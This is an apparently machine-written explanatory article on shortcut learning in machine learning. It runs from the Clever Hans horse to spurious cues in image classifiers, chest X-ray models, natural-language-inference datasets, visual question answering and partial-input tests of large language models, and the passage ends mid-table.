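# Shortcut Learning and Dataset Artifacts as Evidence That Deep Networks Lacked Understanding

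## What a shortcut is and how standard tests miss it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to solve a task by a rule its designers did not intend, such as recognising a horse by the lettering in the corner of the photograph. Such a rule, called a shortcut, scores well on standard test data but fails once an incidental regularity in that data disappears. The term is mainly applied to deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal weights. In the late 2010s these networks were reaching human-level scores on one benchmark after another (a benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to compare systems), but researchers kept finding that some of those scores depended on incidental clues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathered these cases under one name.

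Sceptics of deep learning concluded that networks that score well by using shortcuts understand nothing. Some went further and concluded that fears of superhuman AI were misplaced. Both conclusions depend on what we can infer from a high benchmark score about what a network has learned.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists faced a version of this question in Berlin in 1904. A horse called Hans, trained for four years by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, answered questions by tapping a hoof. He appeared to add, work with fractions, read, spell and name the day of the week for a given date. In September a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched von Osten closely for signals and found none. Strangers could also get correct answers from Hans when von Osten was away, which made deliberate trickery unlikely.

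Stumpf's collaborator Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the people present knew the answer. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes showing the horse cards with numbers on them, sometimes letting the questioner see the card and sometimes making sure that nobody present could. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the answer and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For sums, two people each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so that no human knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the total.

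The cue was the questioner's posture. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they involuntarily jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the cue on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times.

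Machine-learning researchers adopted the term "Clever Hans effect" for success that relies on an unintended cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats Clever Hans effects and shortcuts as the same thing.

### The horse tag and the hospital

The best-known machine case also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two scored almost the same on horses, with average precision (a measure of how reliably the true horse pictures rank above the rest) of 80.45% and 81.60%. To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output for an image, f(x), among the image's d pixels so that the shares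 add up to the output: R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x). A heatmap of these shares shows which parts of the picture contributed most to the decision.

One classifier's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag that nobody had noticed in years of using the benchmark. The team then manipulated the image, as Pfungst had manipulated the questioner. The second classifier no longer detected a horse when they erased the tag, but it did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. For many of the remaining horse pictures, it relied on the hurdles of show-jumping courses.

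The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, not a deep network, though retellings tend to leave this out. Fisher vector classifiers are an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and feeds the summary to a simple linear model. The deep network relied on the horse itself, and erasing the tag left its decision virtually unchanged. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the Fisher vector classifier as identifying horses "almost perfectly", which overstates both its score and how much of that score the tag can explain.

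But the deep network did have a cue of its own, the padding around photographs of aeroplanes. It took only square inputs, so the engineers had padded the edges of oblong photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they went through the heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into clusters. *Model Science* (2025) reports that Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar problem in models that learn without labels, which grouped images by irrelevant features like embedded text logos.

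A pneumonia detector is the usual example of a deep network with a more consequential shortcut. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

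A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The difference in how common pneumonia was at the two training sites explains the drop. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A trivial model that ranked patients only by where the X-ray came from scored 0.861 on the pooled test. A second network, trained to identify the hospital system from the image, was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from both places. The metal token that technicians lay beside the patient to mark left and right helped reveal the source, but most regions of the image were enough on their own.

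This evidence shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue, not that it did. Zech and colleagues therefore built artificial training sets that differed only in how unevenly the disease was spread between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC, new images from the same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
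| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the source hospital revealed about the correct answer, the better the network did on test data from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did elsewhere. I know of no simpler illustration of the problem with benchmark scores than that table, where the model with the best test result is the worst one to use at a new hospital.

The case is also milder than its reputation. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular article by three of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, says the classifier looked only at the tokens. But within a single hospital system the source is the same for every patient and cannot help to rank them, and the pooled network still scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Some of that may come from finer cues, since wards and the emergency department used different scanners and had different pneumonia rates.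 However, the network's score of 0.815 in Indiana is no worse than either figure. At a new hospital, the network mostly lost the advantage it had gained from recognising the old ones. The Indiana score is a rough estimate because there were only 39 pneumonia cases.

Other X-ray models have performed well on images from a new source. *CheXternal* (2021) applied eight models trained on Stanford images to 420 X-rays from the NIH, and none did significantly worse than radiologists. Such tests were rare at the time. *CheXpedition* (2020) cites a finding that only 6% of studies of AI for diagnostic imaging tested it on outside data.

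### Why a random split does not help

Engineers normally collect one pool of examples and divide it at random. The network learns from the larger part, the training data. Engineers hold back the rest, the standard test set, until training is over. This guards against overfitting, where a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples and fails on new ones.

A randomly split test set does not guard against shortcuts, because the split copies the regularities of the pool into both parts. In PASCAL, about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag in both the training and test images. Statisticians call such a test set i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that its items come from the same source as the training items, by the same procedure. If P is that source, the test score of a rule f estimates the probability that f(x) = y for an image x and label y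 drawn from P. Two rules that give the same answers on nearly everything P produces will get nearly the same score, even if they behave very differently elsewhere.

Telling them apart requires a shifted, or "out-of-distribution" (o.o.d.), test set, whose items differ systematically from the training data while the task stays the same. The Indiana X-rays and the sports car with the pasted tag are both examples.

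In a toy example of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so the network could classify the pictures equally well by position, size (counting white pixels) or shape. It did very well on a standard test set with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to go by position.

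Nothing in the training pictures showed that this was a mistake. A network's design partly determines which of the rules that fit those pictures it learns. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters all over the image.

The same paper sorts decision rules into four nested groups. The largest contains all possible rules, including useless ones. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, and the third contains those that also pass the standard test. The fourth contains only the intended rule. Shortcuts are all the rules in the third group except the intended one.

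| Rule for stars and moons | Training data | Standard test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" at any white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture | passes | fails | fails |
| Go by position | passes | passes | fails if positions change |
| Count white pixels | passes | passes | fails if sizes change |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes |

A shifted test exposes only the shortcut it was built to detect. Scrambling the sizes would not have revealed the position rule, so passing such a test rules out reliance on one cue but not on others.

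People also choose which rules belong in the innermost group, the intended ones, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that this choice is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". For complicated tasks nobody can write the intended rule down, which is why engineers train networks on examples. The intended rule is fairly clear for stars and moons but more debatable for X-rays. A doctor who knows that a third of the patients on a ward have pneumonia is right to take that into account, and a model that did so openly would be using good evidence. The hospital cue counts as a shortcut because the researchers wanted a model that detects pneumonia from the lungs and works at any hospital.

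### Score, skill and understanding

People who cite these cases often treat three claims as one: that the score was inflated, that the network lacked the skill, and that it lacked understanding. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

Removing the cue and measuring again is enough to show that a score was inflated. By this standard, the pneumonia detector's 0.931 and Hans's 98% were both inflated.

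Showing that a skill is missing is harder, because performance without the cue has to drop to about the level of guessing. Without the cue, Hans was right at most 10% of the time, which Pfungst attributed to chance. The star-and-moon network also dropped to about the level of guessing, but the pneumonia network did not. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) provides a stronger medical example, citing work on COVID-19 detectors that performed no worse when researchers covered the lungs in the X-ray, which shows that the detectors were not relying on the lungs.

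The drop must also come from losing the cue and not from some other effect of the altered test. Pfungst controlled for this by comparing trials in which Hans wore large blinders but could still see the questioner with trials in which he could not. The horse raved and tore at his lines when fitted with the blinders, so distress could have explained his failures, but he was right in 89% of the trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. Tests of neural networks do not always include such a good control. An X-ray model may do worse at a new hospital because the labels there follow a different convention, or because the patients are less ill.

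The claim about understanding goes further, and it depends on what understanding requires. Stumpf made such a claim in his report of December 1904, writing that four years of patient teaching had not brought out "the slightest trace of conceptual thinking". He took this to support the old philosophical view that animals up to and including the hoofed ones are incapable of it. His evidence was too weak to show this. Von Osten had rewarded correct tapping with carrots and bread while his own head movements gave Hans the cue, so Hans never needed to count to be fed. Because the experiments tested only one horse trained this way, they could not show what a horse would learn from a teacher who kept his head still.

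The star-and-moon network is in the same position, since its training pictures never required it to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues were more careful than Stumpf on this point. They warned against inferring a high-level ability from a benchmark score, but added that they were not implying that deep networks cannot acquire such abilities.

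## Predicting the answer in language inference without reading the premise

Whereas Pfungst removed the cue Hans relied on, language researchers in 2018 removed most of the question and checked whether a model could still find the answer from the remaining cues. They call a model tested this way a partial-input baseline. In the task they used, natural language inference (NLI), a system classifies whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The premise is essential to the task, so a model given only the hypothesis should do little better than guess.

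*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's claim that solving language inference perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". If models could score well without the premise, their scores would be poor evidence of understanding.

### How the clues got into the data

The two largest NLI datasets were SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), with about 550,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000. For SNLI, online workers saw a photo caption and wrote three sentences about it: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. MultiNLI used the same method, but its premises came from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

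People who write many such sentences develop habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker left out the detail and wrote that there were at least three people on the dock. The neutral sentence added a purpose, saying the woman was selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction added a "not".

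The annotators' habits recur throughout the data. Entailed hypotheses use generic words like "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", while neutral ones add a reason or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "never". They also contain "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a caption, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned animals outdoors, puppies running "to catch a stick" and pets on a couch.

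To find the clue words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the class occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A word spread evenly over the classes has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions and a word occurs only in those, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers first added 100 to the raw counts to keep rare words from topping the list by chance.

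Some clues are obvious once pointed out. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. A much less obvious clue is "video games". Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 85.2% of hypotheses containing the phrase were contradictions, though nothing about it suggests one.

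The length of the hypothesis was also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have produced many entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Detecting this overlap requires the premise as well as the hypothesis. A later test called HANS targeted clues of this kind.

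### Scores without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The classifier got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it got 53.9% right on genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

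Poliak and colleagues ran the same test with a neural network on ten datasets, which differed in where the hypotheses came from.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates about the participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
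| SciTail | science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | premises with a word swapped | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | rule-based rewriting | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| DPR | premises with a pronoun replaced | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its largest gains, as a proportion of that baseline's score, came on the two datasets whose hypotheses workers had written for the purpose. This is consistent with the explanation that the workers' writing habits made the labels predictable.

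Two of the other gains had different causes. In FN+, a program made the false hypotheses by swapping in a word that did not fit, and this often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". In a sample that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

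The gain on SPR is harder to call a defect. Its hypotheses state, for example, that a participant in an event was sentient, and the network correctly judged this true of "Mr. Falls" and false of "The campaign". A person without the premise would guess the same way. Poliak and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, since knowledge of the world is part of understanding language, even if the test was not meant to measure it. A hypothesis-only score can therefore reflect both dataset artifacts and common sense, and we cannot tell from the score alone how much comes from each.

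### Easy and hard items

To see how much the clues mattered to NLI systems that read both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets in two. They called an item "easy" if fastText had classified it correctly from the hypothesis alone and "hard" if it had not. They retrained three leading systems and scored them on each part. The best of the three, DIIN, got 86.5% of all SNLI items right, but it got 93.4% of the easy items and only 72.7% of the hard ones. About 67% of the items were easy. On MultiNLI the gap was a little wider, at 87.6% and 64.1%.

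Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the systems relied heavily on artifacts and owed most of their success to the easy items. The claim about easy items is weaker than it sounds, because most of the items were easy. By the arithmetic above, easy items supplied about 72% of DIIN's correct answers on SNLI, but they would have supplied 67% even if DIIN had been equally good at easy and hard items.

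FastText was wrong on every hard item, so a system that only copied its predictions would have scored zero, and random guessing would have scored about a third. DIIN scored 72.7%, so it must have got most of these items right in some other way, probably by using the premise. Hans followed Pfungst's misleading cues, whereas DIIN usually chose the right label even when the wording of the hypothesis pointed to a wrong one. The split shows that the clues inflated DIIN's score, but it does not show that DIIN lacked the skill.

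It is harder to say how much the clues inflated DIIN's accuracy. The clues in hard items often point to the wrong label, so its accuracy without clues is probably higher than 72.7%, somewhere between the two figures. Hard items may also be hard for unrelated reasons. For instance, a mislabelled item is likely to be in the hard set, because any clue to its true label leads the classifier to an answer that counts as wrong.

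Later systems did better on the same hard items. Liu and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models pretrained on large amounts of general text before training on SNLI, which scored 80.3% and 82.7%. Liu and colleagues also built a stricter hard set, in which every known clue phrase in the hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. On this set, InferSent, an older network without such pretraining, scored 58.9%. RoBERTa scored 75.8%, still about 23 points below its 98.9% on the matching easy set. All these models had trained on the same SNLI examples, which contained the clues, so the improvement did not come from cleaner NLI data.

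### Why deleting the easy items does not work

Gururangan and colleagues explain why trying to fix a dataset by discarding the easy items and training only on the hard ones creates new artifacts. Poliak and colleagues found that 84% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "no" in their sample were contradictions. If an engineer starts with 100 such hypotheses and deletes those 84, the remaining 16 are all neutral or entailed, so "no" becomes a perfect sign that the answer is not contradiction. The deletion also removes good examples, such as those from which a model could learn that a dog is an animal. Because the fault lay in the proportions rather than in any single item, Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across the labels instead.

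Liu and colleagues got modest results from filtering the training data. Removing every example that contained a strong clue phrase left 67.4% of SNLI's training set. ESIM, a neural network, scored 70.9% on the strict hard set when retrained on this remainder, up from 68.2% with all the data, but its overall score fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. The strictest filter left only 4% of the data, and ESIM then did worse on both hard and easy items.

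### What a partial-input baseline can establish

A strong partial-input baseline shows that the data contain a usable clue, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that this does not show that models use it. A network that reads both sentences may have learned the clue, ignored it, or combined it with the premise.

A weak baseline, for its part, does not show that the data are clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by planting an artifact in SNLI that no such baseline could detect. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the pair of code words gave away the label:

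| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. A model that sees both code words can score 100% without understanding the sentences.

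In SNLI, a real dataset, Feng and colleagues found a natural counterpart to planted code words. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. When it was also given the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items that had seemed to need the whole premise. For example, given "camera" and the hypothesis that a young boy is crying, the classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because people near cameras in the training captions tended to be smiling. The hard set therefore also contains shortcuts, and some of DIIN's 72.7% may have come from them.

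To find out how a full model uses the premise, researchers have to change the premise and see what happens to the answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing this kind of test for NLI in 2022. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes a crude version that replaces every SNLI premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa, fine-tuned for the task, then did 23.3 percentage points better on easy items than on hard ones, where it fell below chance. So RoBERTa had learned the clues and relied on them when the premise was useless. But Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa must have used the real premises when it had them, because it got 82.7% of the hard items right, far more than a model that disregarded the premise could have.

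### Datasets written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write test items in place of paid workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's original instructions to three models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each rewrite part of the dataset. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written versions, compared with 72% on the human-written one.

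The models were more repetitive than the workers. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, nearly always for a contradiction, and the word "swimming" appeared in roughly a third of all its contradictions. A classifier that looked at only ten words got over 60% on each of the machine-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. Even so, when Proebsting and Poliak checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

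Some newer datasets appear to have far fewer artifacts. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian cultures, the language model Gemma-3-27B scored about 87 on the F1 measure (a combination of precision and recall) when it saw both sentences, but about 24 with the hypothesis alone, against 33.3 for guessing. *SEA-NLI* concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning about both sentences. Feng and colleagues' warning applies to the claim about reasoning. Even the claim about simple artifacts depends on how the model was trained. FastText learned SNLI's clues from hundreds of thousands of its hypotheses, but a general-purpose model that has never trained on a dataset has had no chance to learn its quirks. We would also expect a model to score below guessing if it sensibly answers "neutral" when it has no premise.

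### Do large language models still answer from the hypothesis?

Large language models usually do NLI from a prompt, without training on the dataset, so they have less opportunity to pick up its clues. But they may also favour hypotheses that they already treat as true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing each premise with a random statement about the same people or things. For example, the fact that George Bush resided in Texas does not entail that he is a politician from Texas. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" 41.3% of the time when it had separately labelled the hypothesis true, and 18.8% of the time when it had not. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B showed a similar twofold difference. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. A few of the answers counted as errors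 were correct, since the researchers found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, repeated the test on later models. They measured how much more often a model answered "entailment" when it rated the hypothesis itself as true than when it did not. The difference was 23 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 33 for Mistral-7B. Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt cut these differences to 14 and 23 points, and fine-tuning on made-up but logically valid inferences cut them to 6 and 13. The models could evidently give the premise more weight than they did by default.

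The most recent evidence on the original clues comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight large language models. They deleted all the nouns from both sentences and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

On MultiNLI, R was between 36 and 72 for every system that answered directly, including an older fine-tuned RoBERTa. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer clues, R was between 14 and 29.

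One possible explanation is that the models had seen MultiNLI during pretraining and recognised the items even in mangled form. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the pretraining data available to them and found no link between exposure and robustness. They then built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some of these items imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. When the nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on the imitations than on the other items. When the function words, including negations, were deleted instead, the advantage reversed. So the old clues still help current models, even on items they have never seen.

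But this test, like "Something is happening," shows only what models do with a damaged item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis themselves say the result is more informative about the benchmark than about the model. With the text intact, the language models scored between 51% and 78% on ANLI, where guessing gives about 33%.

Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasons before it answers, scored highest. It was also the only one that did not fit the pattern. It did better on intact ANLI than on intact MultiNLI, and without nouns it kept a similar share of its performance on each (38% and 43%). Together with Cheng and colleagues' results, this suggests that models rely on the hypothesis mainly when they answer without reasoning first. The evidence is still thin, since Grok 4.7 answered only 400 items per task and the study included no current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

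## Answering questions without the passage or the image

Models could partly do reading comprehension, like language inference, with half of the input missing. A reading-comprehension test consists of a passage and a question about it, and many papers that introduced such tests never reported how well a model could do with only one of the two. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) measured this for five popular datasets. To test models on the passage alone, they shuffled the questions, so that each passage kept its answer but came with an unrelated question. To test them on the question alone, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. They then trained existing networks on the altered data.

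| Dataset | Passage and question | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

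In the Children's Book Test, a model reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next one, choosing from ten candidates, so guessing gives 10%. For verbs and prepositions, the network did slightly better without the story. Answering this way is reasonable, since anyone who knows English can often supply a missing preposition from the sentence around it, but a good score on these items is therefore no evidence that a model followed the story.

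The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 tasks that a program generates from templates. Networks given only the passage answered more than half of the questions correctly on 14 of the tasks. On one task, a network given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for one given both the passage and the question.

CNN and SQuAD held up best. In both CNN and Who-did-What, the model must supply a name missing from a sentence about the news, but in CNN every name is replaced with an arbitrary marker. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that networks did well on Who-did-What, which kept the real names, by memorising facts about particular people. In SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), a model answers by selecting a span of the passage, and F1 measures how much its words overlap with the correct answer. The question-only model unsurprisingly scored just 4.0, because it had to find the answer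 among random words. The low score rules out one kind of clue, but Jia and Liang had already shown in 2017 that distracting sentences added to the passage could mislead SQuAD models.

### Tennis, two and yes

Visual question answering (VQA) replaces the passage with a picture. *VQA* (Antol et al., 2015) introduced one of the most widely used datasets, with 614,163 questions that online workers wrote about 204,721 photographs. A network given only the question got 50.4% right, and adding the photograph raised this to 57.8%. On yes/no questions, the photograph added only two percentage points.

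People answering without the photograph got 40.8%, ten points less than the network, though with the photograph they got 83.3%. The network did better without the photograph because it had learned in training how often each answer was correct for each type of question. Researchers call these regularities language priors. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time.

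Some of these priors reflect facts about the world, such as most bananas being yellow. Others are dataset artifacts. The workers were looking at the photograph when they wrote their questions, so they tended to ask whether there was a clock tower only when there was one.

### Two ways of weakening the priors

Making every answer equally common across the whole dataset would not have solved the problem, because a model could still learn which answers go with which questions. The answers to each question also have to vary, so that P(answer | question) is spread out as well as P(answer).

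Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for a second photograph for each question. They showed workers the question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the photograph gives the same answer both times, so it must get at least one wrong. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, does not fully prevent this shortcut. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, since few pictures show, for example, bananas that are not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the question turned out to have the same answer for both photographs.

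Goyal and colleagues tested four networks on the old and new data. The last column gives the scores after retraining on the full balanced set, about twice as large as the original.

| Network | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Simple network with image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
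| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| MCB (winner of the 2016 VQA challenge) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

The drop between the first two columns proves, as Goyal and colleagues argued, that the networks had exploited language priors. But the network without images lost just as much as the others. MCB outscored it by 12.2 points on the original test and by 12.8 on the balanced one, and the leads of the other two networks also hardly changed. The priors had inflated every score by six or seven points, but the networks gained about as much from the photographs on both tests.

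That gain was small, however. When trained on the original data, HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. After retraining on balanced data, it gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) redivided the existing questions and photographs between training and testing. They grouped all questions with the same opening words and the same answer, such as "What color is the" questions with the answer "white", and assigned each whole group to either the training or the test data. The most common sport was tennis in the training data and skiing in the test data. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

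Scores fell much further than on VQA v2. On the version made from the first VQA dataset, MCB dropped from 61.0% to 34.4%, another network, SAN, from 55.9% to 26.9%, and a question-only network from 48.2% to 20.2%. Agrawal and colleagues then built a network, based on SAN, that recognises what is in the picture separately from working out what kind of answer the question needs. It did significantly better than SAN.

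These drops make the networks seem to use the images less than they did. On yes/no questions, MCB fell from 81.6% to 38.0%, which is worse than chance. If the "yes" and "no" answers to the same kind of question fall on opposite sides of the split, a network is trained on only one of them and can learn never to give the other. Learning which answers are common in training therefore lowers a network's score on VQA-CP, whereas on VQA v2 it only stops helping. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, MCB still got 39.9% right, down from 52.2%, while the question-only network fell from 28.8% to 8.3%. MCB must have got many of those answers from the photograph.

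### Choosing an answer without the question

Researchers test large language models mostly with multiple-choice questions. For these, the equivalent of a hypothesis-only test is to delete the question and keep the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this with four open models on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, many at college level) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a description). Each question had four options, so guessing gives 25%. The models did better than always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of 12 cases, and LLaMA-2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag.

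In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested twelve later models, and all of them scored well above chance when given only the answer options. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning step by step before answering helped less without the question than with it, raising scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the question was included.

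Most models did far better on ARC and MMLU with the question than without it, so the answer options alone cannot explain their normal scores. The exceptions were GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R on SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. They scored about the same with or without the question when they answered immediately, but the question made a noticeable difference when they reasoned first.

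### Removing the image from current benchmarks

Current models that accept images also do well without them. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy from text alone on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological. They sent the questions without the images and did not tell the models that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

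That percentage is hard to interpret because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans, so a model that normally scores 80% would keep more than 60% of its accuracy by guessing at random. Raw accuracies are more informative, and the table shows them for three of the benchmarks. The blind scores are calculated from the number of questions that Asadi and colleagues report each model answered correctly without images.

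| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1, with / without images | Gemini-2.5-Pro, with / without | Gemini-3-Pro, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25% | 76.0% / 47.9% | 68.0% / 49.6% | 81.0% / 44.6% |
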